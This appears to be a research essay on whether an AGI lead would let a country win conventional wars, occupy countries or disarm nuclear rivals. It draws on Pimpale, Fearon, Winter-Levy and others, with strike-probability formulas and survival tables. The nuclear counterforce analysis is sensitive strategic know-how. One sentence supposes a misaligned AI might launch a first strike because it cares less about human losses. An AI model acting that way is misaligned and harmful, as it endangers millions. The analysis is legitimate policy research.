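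The stalemate fits Biddle's view that new technology changes little between equally skilled armies. So does Azerbaijan's quick victory over a less prepared Armenian army in 2020. Biddle argued in his later book *Military Power* that how armies use their forces explains victory better than either technology or numbers, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*.

But Ukraine is a war between armies with similar technology, and neither side controls the air. It shows what cheap drones do when both sides have them, but is much weaker evidence of how an army with AGI would fare against one without it. Weisiger accepts that AGI would give an army real advantages. He expects them to be large against an unprepared enemy and smaller against an advanced one, partly because armies could get much of the benefit of fast decisions from AI well short of AGI. He also has in mind AGI that makes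 better and faster decisions with recognisable weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to invent weapons nobody has thought of, and jammers and nets might be useless against those.

### Could the leader outthink and find its enemy?

Weisiger doubts that intelligence alone could win a war easily, because a sensible enemy acts unpredictably. If a defender can guard only one of two roads and tosses a coin to choose, even the best strategist in the world will run into the guards half the time. Germany's plan to conquer France in 1940 was brilliant but also a gamble, because the French and British might have cut off the attacking army if they had noticed sooner that it was coming through the Ardennes forest.

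Much of war is more predictable than a coin toss, though, and in those parts an AI that plans further ahead than its opponent could set traps. Pruet and colleagues describe moves that look attractive but turn out badly many steps later. An AI that could see ten steps ahead might lure an enemy whose AI could see only five into such a move. The advantage could appear suddenly, once one side could plan far enough ahead to see where a typical trap leads. The argument is theoretical, and it seems strongest for things like supply routes, where a planner can calculate what will happen. Jamming, bad weather and false information would reduce how far ahead either side could see.

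An army also has to find its targets. AI can combine satellite pictures, radio signals and radar much faster than human analysts can, but ScienceBlog reports that the RAND team expects AI to help forces hide as well. "Fog of war machines" would direct decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. An approximate answer is often good enough to aim a missile, even though, as the team points out, combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Missing data is a more serious limit, because even a superintelligence can't analyse information that its sensors never collected.

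Suppose a rival has 100 missile launchers and 900 decoys. If the leading country can't tell them apart, one strike in ten hits a launcher. If its AI can rule out 90% of the decoys, 190 possible targets remain, and just over half of the strikes hit launchers. The rival could restore the original odds by increasing its decoys to 9,000, so the result would depend on the price of a convincing decoy.

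### Could an army learn to use its robots in time?

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a country's gains from a military innovation depend on what it costs and how much the armed forces must reorganise to use it. Inventing it first does not guarantee success. Britain built the first true aircraft carrier in 1918, but by 1941 Japan and the United States were better at fighting with carriers. Robots might require even more reorganisation, since they would threaten the careers of many of the officers who had to introduce them.

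The RAND team also treats adoption as partly an organisational problem. Officers would have to accept the loss of many machines and resist adding expensive features to each one. Senior commanders would still set the aims, and local units would decide how to achieve them. The team doesn't expect one brilliant AI at headquarters to direct every robot, because units at the front know things that headquarters doesn't. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that the obstacle was a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information, and several experts thought that leaders needed safe places to experiment with AI.

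AGI could speed up adoption, but Weisiger expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find. If the leading country attacked within months of reaching AGI, it would be relying on its least tested machines, but if it waited until it trusted them, its rival might have AGI too.

### Destroying an army and governing a country

The United States failed to impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq, and Weisiger thinks AGI might make imposing a government harder. People who suspected that all the occupier's messages were AI propaganda could become more determined to resist, even when the messages were true.

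Occupying a country also takes large numbers of troops. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents as a common minimum. By that standard, an occupier would need about 500,000 personnel for a country of 25 million people, and 28 million for China. By Denain and Rivière's estimates, 1.5 million humanoid robots could be in wartime service by the end of 2030. If every robot could do a soldier's job, that would be enough to occupy a country of 75 million. Robots on police duty would probably last longer than robots in battle, but occupying China would still take many more years of production.

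Aschenbrenner describes how a dictator might control their own population with millions of robot police, mass surveillance and nearly perfect lie detection. An occupier could use the same methods, with machines that speak the local language and watch every street. The Taliban won in Afghanistan partly by outlasting American patience, but an occupier with no soldiers to lose might be willing to stay much longer.

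Robot police would be better at preventing an uprising than at creating a government that people accepted. An occupier that wanted a stable ally would still need local officials the population trusted, and those officials would be obvious targets for the resistance. An occupier that wanted only a port, a mine or a strip of territory would need far fewer robots and much less cooperation from the population.

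## Could AGI disarm a nuclear rival?

AGI would probably make it easier to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. But the attack would have to be nearly perfect, and the attacker couldn't test it in advance. Against Russia or China, it would probably succeed only if the attacker were several years ahead and the rival did little to protect its weapons.

### What would the attack involve?

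According to public estimates from early 2025, Russia had about 4,300 usable nuclear warheads, the United States about 3,700 and China about 600. Russia and the United States each had roughly 1,700 deployed on missiles or at bomber bases. Britain and France had fewer than 300 each, and North Korea perhaps 50. China's arsenal is growing fastest, and the Pentagon expects it to reach about 1,000 by 2030.

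To disarm one of these countries, an attacker would have to do several things almost at once. It would have to stop the rival from launching on warning, that is, firing its missiles while the attacker's warheads are still in the air. It would have to destroy the missiles in silos, and find and destroy the mobile launchers and submarines. Cutting the links the rival's leaders use to order retaliation would gain it some time. It would also have to intercept whatever the rival's surviving forces fired. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds that the attacker's leaders must be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

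A disarming strike would be easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime. In his longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale explains that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and that bombers and many submarines also sit at known bases. The attacker would then have to search only for the few submarines at sea. In a crisis, the launchers would move into the countryside and more submarines would leave port, making the search much harder.

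Disarming Russia would take a very large attack, even with the advantage of surprise. In 2006 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press worked out how the United States might do it in a surprise attack. They counted 799 targets and allowed 2,890 warheads for them, or about 3.6 each. The United States has far fewer warheads deployed today, although it could load more from storage, or it might need fewer if they were more accurate.

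### Why might AI make it affordable?

Pimpale argues that all of these tasks are physically possible, and that deterrence has lasted because doing them all on the necessary scale would cost too much. He measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender spends $10 for every $1 its opponent spends, so the opponent can easily afford to keep adding missiles.

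If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million for a missile, the leader would spend only ten cents to counter each dollar the rival spent. Similar savings would apply to the satellites, underwater drones and accurate missiles that the rest of the attack requires. Pimpale thinks AI could cut costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because so much of the money spent on aerospace equipment goes to design, testing and paperwork. For example, a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

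The company accounts he uses suggest that tenfold savings would be hard to reach. At the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration take 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold saving would also require manufacturing costs to fall by a factor of three to five. Cheaper components and longer production runs might provide some of that reduction.

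The argument also depends on the rival's costs staying high. A rival whose AI was seven months behind would presumably get similar savings about seven months later, and could spend them on missiles, decoys and tunnels. So the cost-exchange ratio would turn decisively against the rival only if the leader's costs kept falling much faster than the rival's.

### Launch on warning and silos

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Infrared satellites detect the launch and radars confirm it, which leaves leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide whether to fire back before the warheads land. American officials have historically preferred to wait for an explosion before firing back. Russia announced in 2024 that it might respond to reliable information about a massive launch, and China has built satellites and radars that would let it do the same.

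An attacker could shorten its rival's warning time by firing from submarines near the coast. On a low, flat path, the submarines' missiles could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. Pimpale considers this the part of the attack that depends least on AI, because navies already have the submarines and missiles. AI might gain the attacker a few more minutes by finding flaws in the warning system's software. The attacker would only have to make the operators doubt what they were seeing, not take control of the system. A rival could respond by preparing to decide faster, at the risk of reacting to a false alarm, or by relying less on missiles in silos.

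Satellites can easily locate silos, but only a near-direct hit will destroy one. Planners estimate the chance that a warhead does so with the formula

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²),

where R is the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo, and C is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If both are 200 metres, the chance is 50 percent. Improving the accuracy to 100 metres raises it to 94 percent, and at 50 metres it is almost certain.

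Better accuracy would also let the attacker use smaller warheads. R grows with the cube root of explosive power, so a warhead that lands twice as close needs an eighth of the power. Lieber and Press found in 2017 that missiles had become far more accurate since the Cold War. Pimpale expects further improvements to bring the average error down to a few metres. An attack with very small warheads might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, and he fears leaders would be more willing to order it.

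Accuracy doesn't help, though, when a missile fails to launch or breaks up in flight. If one in ten failed, a perfectly accurate attack with one warhead per silo would leave 10 percent of the silos intact. Two warheads per silo, from separate missiles, would leave 1 percent. The United States keeps 400 silo-based missiles, so destroying 99 percent of their silos would take 800 warheads.

### Finding mobile launchers

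Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they hide under bridges, under nets or in tunnels, and move at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to finding these trucks because governments collect more satellite images and radio signals than analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can take pictures to train an AI on. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that AI might shrink the area an attacker had to search and bomb by orders of magnitude. More radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would help too.

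His co-author Nikita Lalwani points out that the cheapest countermeasures need no advanced technology. The rival could hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster. In a crisis, it could also attack the satellites.

Decoys are more useful against a disarming attack than in ordinary war, because the attacker has to hit every launcher. In the earlier example of 100 launchers and 900 decoys, an attacker that couldn't tell them apart would need 2,000 warheads to aim two at each. AI that ruled out 90 percent of the decoys would reduce this to 380. But if it mistook one of the 100 real launchers for a decoy, that launcher's missile would survive.

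Sabotaging the launchers with mouse-sized drones, as Aschenbrenner suggests, would avoid nuclear explosions and fallout, which might make an attack more tempting. But a drone that small can't cross a continent by itself, let alone chase a submarine. The attacker would have to bring large numbers of them close to guarded bases deep inside the rival's territory, and the rival might raise the alarm if it caught even one.

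### Finding submarines

Submarines at sea are harder to find than targets on land. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines in a noisy ocean that covers tens of millions of square miles. The newest submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other.

The United States once tracked most Soviet missile submarines. They were noisy, and many had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had placed underwater microphones. In the mid-1980s, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet was confident he knew where they all were. Pimpale thinks the country has since lost that ability against Russia and China. In 2018, a retired naval intelligence officer said the United States couldn't count on finding even China's relatively noisy submarines in a crisis.

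Pimpale proposes radar satellites that would detect a submarine's wake on the surface, laser satellites that could detect submarines down to about 200 metres, and underwater drones that would follow any submarine they found. Radar works best against submarines that are shallow or moving fast, lasers can't penetrate cloud, and neither works under sea ice. He doesn't expect any of these methods to be enough alone, but thinks a country with sufficiently powerful AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor to track nearly all of a rival's submarines within two to four years.

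Knowing roughly where a submarine is may not be enough to destroy it. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern submarine within 2.25 miles, an area of about 16 square miles. An hour after an attacker loses track of it, a submarine moving at a quiet 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 100 square miles, and the attacker would need at least seven depth charges to cover that area. If the submarine had been moving at 20 knots, the attacker would need more than 100 depth charges. An attacker therefore has to follow each submarine almost continuously until the attack.

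Winter-Levy doubts that underwater drones could do this over whole oceans, since most can't travel far or communicate well without being detected. Rivals could sabotage sensors in waters they control, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who concluded that missile submarines would probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

The political scientist James Fearon relays one possible response to submarines becoming easy to detect at sea in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy navies. Satellites might still spot the submarines, but drones would struggle to follow them into the lakes.

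Pimpale thinks a rival couldn't adapt its fleet in time, because a new class of submarine would take five to seven years to build even with AI's help. But loudspeakers and decoys take much less time to build, so the rival would have some protection while it waited for the new submarines.

### Cutting the command links

A country can't retaliate if its forces never receive the order. The United States relies on more than 150 systems to detect attacks, advise its leaders and send orders. Its links to submarines are among the most exposed. Pimpale explains that the radio stations on land are large, easy targets. Aircraft can replace these stations but transmit at 200 kilowatts instead of 1,800, so an attacker might jam their signal.

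Silos are easier to communicate with because they can be connected by buried cables, and a country can lay many spare cables cheaply. The deepest command bunkers, about 700 metres underground, would probably survive a direct nuclear hit. Their locations are already known, so AI couldn't make them more vulnerable by finding them.

AGI might help a disarming strike most through hacking. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that nuclear weapons are not connected to a network and rely on fairly primitive technology, but they accept that AI might break into the systems that transmit launch orders. Fearon recommends isolating those systems more thoroughly and using printed tables of random codes. Stuxnet shows that isolation can fail. But an attacker would have to stay hidden in the network until the day of the attack, and couldn't test its software on the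 real system without risking discovery.

Killing a country's leaders or cutting them off from their forces wouldn't necessarily prevent retaliation either. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Russia's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, reportedly lets officers in a bunker launch if they lose contact with Moscow. Pimpale estimates that killing a country's leaders would delay its response by only about ten minutes. That delay would help an attacker who already knew where the remaining weapons were and could reach them quickly.

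### Stopping the missiles that survive

The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against intercontinental missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of success. If their failures were independent, firing three at the same warhead would stop it about 91 percent of the time. At three per warhead, the force could engage 14 warheads. If each warhead came with nine decoys that the defenders couldn't distinguish from it, the force could engage only one warhead and its decoys.

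Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to build thousands more interceptors on the ground and put about 100,000 in orbit. The orbiting interceptors would revive Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s American plan that proved too expensive. The Trump administration is already pursuing a related project called Golden Dome. At Pimpale's illustrative price of $100,000 each, the orbiting interceptors would cost $10 billion, or about 1 percent of the American defence budget, plus the cost of launching and replacing them.

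His comparison between one interceptor and one missile leaves out how many interceptors each missile requires. An interceptor in low orbit is usually over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. A forum post, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile during its ascent. At $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million, 160 times as much as a $1 million missile. Real intercontinental missiles cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so the true ratio would be much lower, but building a missile could still be cheaper than defending against it.

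By the same estimate, 100,000 interceptors could stop only about 60 missiles launched together from one area. That might be enough to catch the few missiles that survive a nearly perfect first strike, as Pimpale intends, but it would not protect a country whose first strike had failed. Interceptors could also attack warheads later in flight, when more interceptors would be within reach, but then they would face the decoys.

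Winter-Levy says American officials have discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's missiles but definitely not Russia's. He also expects rivals to mislead an AI-run defence by staging missile tests that teach it the wrong patterns.

Even a perfect missile defense would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon suggests that a desperate country could release underwater drones near ports, or smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields. AGI might become very good at catching smugglers, but it would have to catch all of them to rule out an attack.

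### How many weapons would survive?

Suppose a rival has 400 launchers, each carrying one missile with one warhead, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. On average, four launchers survive. If the attacks are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 percent.

Missile defence improves these odds a great deal. If it stops 90 percent of the missiles that survive, each launcher has only a one in 1,000 chance of landing a warhead on the attacker. The chance that none does is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 67 percent. In general it is

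(1 − qr)ⁿ,

where n is the number of launchers, q is the chance that a launcher survives, and r is the chance that its missile gets through.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 400 | No launcher survives | No warhead lands, if defences stop 90% | No warhead lands, if defences stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | almost 0% | 2% | 67% |
| 95% | 20 | almost 0% | 13% | 82% |
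| 99% | 4 | 2% | 67% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% | 96% | over 99% |

A first strike that destroys 99 percent of the launchers, combined with a defence that stops 90 percent of missiles, would probably protect the attacker, though there would still be a one in three chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its territory. Neither would be enough alone, which is why the combination worries people more than either part.

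Real failures are not independent, and the outcome depends heavily on what causes they share. Suppose the 99 percent figure is right on average, but the whole attack depends on one piece of software. There is then a 99 percent chance that the attack destroys all 400 launchers and a 1 percent chance that it destroys none, leaving the attacker facing 400 missiles. The average number of surviving launchers is still four, but the chance of complete success is 99 percent instead of 2 percent.

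The odds could also be worse than the table suggests, because a single failure can spare many of the rival's missiles at once. Engineers might arrive at 99 percent by testing missiles and sensors one at a time, but those tests would not measure the risk that a spy warns the rival or a decoy fools every sensor. If the chance of such a failure were 20 percent, the chance of escaping unharmed would fall from 67 percent to about 54 percent. Such a failure might let the rival launch hundreds of missiles.

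Submarines are an extreme case of this problem because one can carry up to 200 warheads. If one submarine escaped and fired them all, a defence that stopped 90 percent would let 20 through.

### What could even superintelligence not know?

Fearon objects to answering every difficulty by assuming that superintelligence would find a solution. If we can credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow, he argues, no defence could stop it and there is nothing left to discuss. He prefers to ask what AGI couldn't do. Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of RAND do the same in a 2025 paper, which looks for limits that physics and the mathematics of computing place on any computer.

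One limit Fearon identifies is randomness, since even AGI couldn't predict a coin toss. In the late 1970s, the United States planned to move 200 missiles at random among 4,600 shelters, so that an attacker would have to destroy 23 shelters for each missile. Randomness protects a launcher only while nobody is watching it. If satellites could observe it continuously, an attacker could follow it to its shelter.

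Another limit is missing information. Suppose ten launchers and ten decoys drive into a tunnel and come out in a different order. If the sensors can't detect any difference between them, no amount of computing will reveal which is which.

According to Fearon, Geist goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, arguing that combining the sensor data for such an attack may be too hard even for quantum computers. The difficulty is working out which readings belong to the same object. If two satellites each photograph 20 similar trucks, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the two sets. Computers have reliable shortcuts for comparing two sets, but not for three or more.

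That doesn't prove the attack impossible, because a problem that is intractable in the worst case can still be easy in most real cases. Winter-Levy says he isn't sure he would go as far as Geist. But a disarming attack leaves much less room for approximate answers than an ordinary war does, and the rival would try to create the hardest cases.

Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks it could act as a "fog of war machine" and so let nuclear deterrence hold. If he is right, AGI might not make the battlefield more transparent overall. But a country with much better AI might see through deceptions designed by an older system.

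Fearon's strongest objection is that nobody can rehearse the attack. To be 95 percent confident that a missile fails less than 1 percent of the time, engineers would need about 300 consecutive successful test flights. They could in principle do that for a missile, but not for an attack on every submarine, launcher and command post of a real enemy. Any simulation of that attack would leave out the enemy's secret countermeasures. AGI could build a far better simulation, but it couldn't check the parts that mattered most.

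### Would a government take the gamble?

Nikita Lalwani asks us to imagine an adviser telling the president that an AI system knows with 100 percent certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to decide whether to believe the system, and then whether to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that basis. Rodriguez (2026), summarising Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, writes that even if AI made a first strike 95 percent effective, the geopolitical stakes would remain unchanged.

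A strike that destroyed 95 percent of China's 600 warheads would leave 30. The same success rate against Russia's 1,700 deployed warheads would leave 85. Some of the remaining warheads might fail or be intercepted, but a few of them could kill millions of people.

Strategists disagree about how much that would matter. Most academics who study deterrence think a first strike is pointless unless it destroys nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons, because the surviving ones could still do unacceptable damage. American governments have long planned for "damage limitation", because they see losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could be useful without making a first strike perfect. It might make American threats more believable by reducing what the United States would lose if it carried them out.

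Governments also differ in how much damage they would accept. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an authoritarian state, or a misaligned AI, might attack with a smaller advantage than a democracy would need, because it would care less about the people it might lose.

The leader might also get its way without attacking. In Pimpale's longer study, it could build its sensors and interceptors openly and let the rival conclude that resistance was hopeless. This would avoid a nuclear war if it worked, but the rival would see the threat coming and have years to respond. Neither side could be sure whether an attack would succeed, so a cautious rival might give in to a leader that would never have dared to attack.

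### Would the rival have time to adapt?

Much of the disagreement between Pimpale and his critics is about timing. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on how quickly AI progress becomes a military advantage and how quickly the rival can protect its weapons. If the advantage comes first, the rival will be vulnerable for a period.

| Development | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| New reconnaissance satellites | At least a year or two (Pimpale) |
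| Enough sensors to track nearly all submarines | 2 to 4 years (Pimpale) |
| Golden Dome missile defence | 3 years (Trump administration) |
| The ability to disarm a nuclear rival, after gaining a large enough AI lead | 2 to 5 years (Pimpale) |
| A new class of submarine, built with AI's help | 5 to 7 years (Pimpale) |

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers the estimate for Golden Dome generous. Even so, all of these times are longer than America's current seven-month lead over China in AI. Pimpale assumes that a country will get further ahead, perhaps by keeping its research secret and using its AI to build better AI, and then answer each countermeasure faster than the rival can produce the next. Fearon assumes that the rival will notice the threat and act on it, but not that it has AGI, because many of his countermeasures use existing technology. He accepts that how quickly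 and how well a country responds would depend on its politics and bureaucracy.

Fearon's assumption would be least likely to hold in an intelligence explosion. If AGI let the leader build everything four times as fast, Pimpale's two to five years would shrink to between six and 15 months, and a seven-month lead would be long enough only in the fastest case. With a two-year lead, the leader could finish before the rival had AGI. The rival could still adopt a riskier posture within days by sending its launchers into the countryside and more submarines to sea, but it couldn't replace its fleet.

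Software could change much faster than satellites and interceptors. Winter-Levy points out that an AI might suddenly get much better at interpreting data the United States already collects. China might not notice that, but it would almost certainly notice 100,000 new interceptors in orbit. The leading country might therefore know where most of its rival's weapons were before it had a missile defence that could stop the rest. If it attacked then, it would have to destroy well over 99.9 percent of the launchers to be reasonably sure of escaping retaliation (see the table of survival chances). If it waited for the interceptors, it would lose much of the surprise.

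Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly consider gradual progress, and they accept that a sudden leap could change their conclusion. They still expect armed forces to take time to test new systems and rewrite their plans. That seems likely when the attacker could lose several cities through a single mistake, though a government that feared losing its lead might be tempted to skip some tests.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a country time, which is useful only if the country can develop or obtain advanced AI. According to the post, China will probably be able to do so, and the United States probably could not disarm China even after reaching AGI first. Russia has a far larger arsenal than China but almost no AI industry. It could probably deter an attack for years, but its defences might eventually become obsolete unless a country such as China supplied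 it with AI.

Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm. North Korea has few warheads, no strong AI industry and no fleet of quiet missile submarines. If it had 50 launchers, an attack with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one would have about a 60 percent chance of destroying them all. If missile defences stopped 90 percent of the missiles from surviving launchers, the chance that no warhead landed would rise to about 95 percent. North Korea's conventional artillery could still devastate Seoul, though, and China might intervene. Britain and France also have small arsenals, but they keep them largely or entirely on submarines and belong to NATO. A country that attacked one of them might therefore have to disarm the other and the United States on the same day.

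## What could the leader gain if nuclear deterrence holds?

If rivals could still destroy the leader's cities, conventional dominance would be most useful against countries without nuclear weapons, though it might also let the leader win limited disputes with nuclear powers. Getting other countries to obey without a fight would be harder, because weak states have often refused demands from much stronger ones.

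### Who would be exposed?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. More than 180 do not, although a few dozen of those are allies of a country that does.

| Target | What conventional dominance might obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| State with no nuclear protector | Territory, resources or a change of government | Occupation, and the reaction of other countries |
| Ally of a nuclear power | A quick, limited seizure of territory | The protector may risk nuclear war |
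| Nuclear power, over a lesser stake | Concessions on islands, borders or distant partners | How much the rival cares |
| Nuclear power, over its survival | Very little | Nuclear retaliation |

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves". The winner is usually the side that cares more and will run a higher risk of nuclear war.

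A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a government can hold out in a crisis and get something worth V, but runs a risk p of a nuclear war that would cost it C. Holding out is worthwhile only if

p < V/(V + C).

Suppose an island is worth 10 to the leader and 20 to the rival, and a nuclear war would cost each of them 1,000. To get the island, the leader will accept about a 1 percent risk of nuclear war and the rival about 2 percent, so the leader should give way first, even if it has better robots. If the rival's survival is at stake and is worth 900 to it, the rival will accept a risk of about 47 percent.

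### The American atomic monopoly

The closest precedent for a single country holding a revolutionary military technology is the American atomic monopoly, which lasted from the first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The stockpile figures below come from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter by the political scientist Paul Avey.

| Year | American bombs | Relations with the Soviet Union |
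|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Moscow drops its request for an occupation zone in Japan, but talks on Romania and Bulgaria fail |
| 1946 | 9 | Soviet troops leave Iran, and Moscow stops pressing Turkey over the Turkish Straits |
| 1947 | 13 | Moscow signs a peace treaty with Italy after failing to get a role in governing it |
| 1948 | 50 | Communists take over Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
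| 1949 | 170 | The blockade ends in May, and the Soviet Union tests a bomb in August |

The United States wanted a say in how the Soviet Union ran Eastern Europe. Gill's *Cold War Origins* describes a short period of Soviet concessions after the bomb appeared. It ended in September 1945 at a London conference, where the Americans tried to influence the governments of Romania and Bulgaria. The United States also failed to get Soviet agreement to its plan for international control of atomic weapons.

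The monopoly seems to have done more to limit what the Soviet Union attempted next. Avey argues that Stalin avoided direct confrontation partly because he feared an atomic attack. Even in the Berlin blockade, Soviet forces cut the land routes to an isolated city but made few preparations for a wider war, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat when the Western powers supplied the city by air. Avey concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed an American nuclear response when they planned the blockade.

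The United States had several reasons not to attack, and the simplest was a shortage of bombs. An early war plan called for dropping 196 bombs on 20 Soviet cities when only nine existed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*. The planners didn't know the size of the stockpile. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) estimates that defeating the Soviet Union would have taken about 400 bombs, and reports that President Harry Truman looked "grim and gray" when he learned in 1947 how few there were. The stockpile reached neither number before the monopoly ended.

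Using the bombs would have been slow as well. Until mid-1948 the Air Force had only 30 to 35 aircraft that could carry them. Assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day, so preparing the 50 bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack late that year, half of the simulated bombs missed by more than three kilometres.

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, and the Western powers could gather only about ten in Europe. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun the continent within two to six months, so the Soviet Union could in effect hold Western Europe hostage. The planners didn't believe atomic bombs alone would win the war, so they expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry and then raise a new army to return.

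Some American planners considered preventive war, meaning war begun to stop a rival from growing stronger. The historian Gentile writes that the idea became widespread, but that its supporters were often cryptic about it because it went against an American ideal of never striking first. Leaders also doubted that the public would accept such a war so soon after the last one.

American officials expected the US nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* explains that predictions of when other countries would get the bomb strongly influenced policy. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

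### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

In the late 1940s the United States could destroy cities with atomic bombs but had too few soldiers in Europe to defend its allies there. A leader with AGI and conventional dominance would be in nearly the opposite position, because its robots could take a port or an oilfield without destroying it. It could therefore threaten to use them over much smaller disputes than the United States could with atomic bombs. But its main rivals could respond with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union couldn't do at the time.

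Unlike an atomic bomb, AGI might also speed up its own improvement. But the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while today's American lead in AI is about seven months. A leader that spent its first two years building an army, as the United States spent the late 1940s building bombs, might lose its monopoly before the army was ready.

The United States after 1991 is probably a better guide to conventional dominance. It could defeat almost any non-nuclear army, while Russia and China kept their nuclear weapons. It drove Serbian forces out of Kosovo and overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq. Yet it didn't prevent North Korea from building a bomb, or Russia from invading Georgia in 2008 and annexing Crimea in 2014.

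### Do nuclear weapons make demands more successful?

Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which aims to stop someone from acting, from compellence, which aims to make them act or give something up. Compellence is generally harder. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether nuclear weapons help with compellence, using 210 threats that states made against each other between 1918 and 2001. Each threat combined a demand for change with a warning of force. They counted a threat as a success only if the target met every demand without the challenger having to use force.

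| Challenger | Share of threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Had no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

These figures don't prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Nuclear states made only about 50 of the threats, and ten succeeded. Five more successes would have raised their rate to about 30 percent. After Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for conventional strength, past conflicts and the importance of the issue, they found no statistically significant difference between the success rates of nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. The result was the same when they used the number of warheads each state had instead of whether it had any.

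They explain the result by arguing that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to enforcing most demands. A nuclear attack can't free hostages, and it might ruin the territory the attacker wants. It would also provoke a severe diplomatic backlash, usually over an issue that doesn't threaten the attacker's survival. Targets know this, so they doubt the threat. Iran held American diplomats hostage for more than a year, and the Taliban refused to hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001, even though the United States had nuclear weapons.

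Some weaker states have gone further and attacked a nuclear power. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukrainian troops occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. All of them bet that their opponent wouldn't use nuclear weapons over a limited loss. That bet would be riskier against a leader with AGI, because the leader could respond with robots instead of nuclear weapons.

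The figures may understate what a leader could achieve, mainly because robots could seize things and their owner could use them without breaking the taboo on nuclear weapons. The definition of success also excludes gains won by war. Iraq ignored the demand to leave Kuwait, and Argentina ignored the demand to leave the Falklands, but both then lost what they had taken. A leader that could fight with few losses might not care much whether its threats worked.

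### Why does Kroenig find the opposite?

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He reports in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) that states with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals 53 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for states with the smaller one. Counted by crisis, at least one state with the larger arsenal got what it wanted in 11 of the 20, and at least one with the smaller arsenal did in four.

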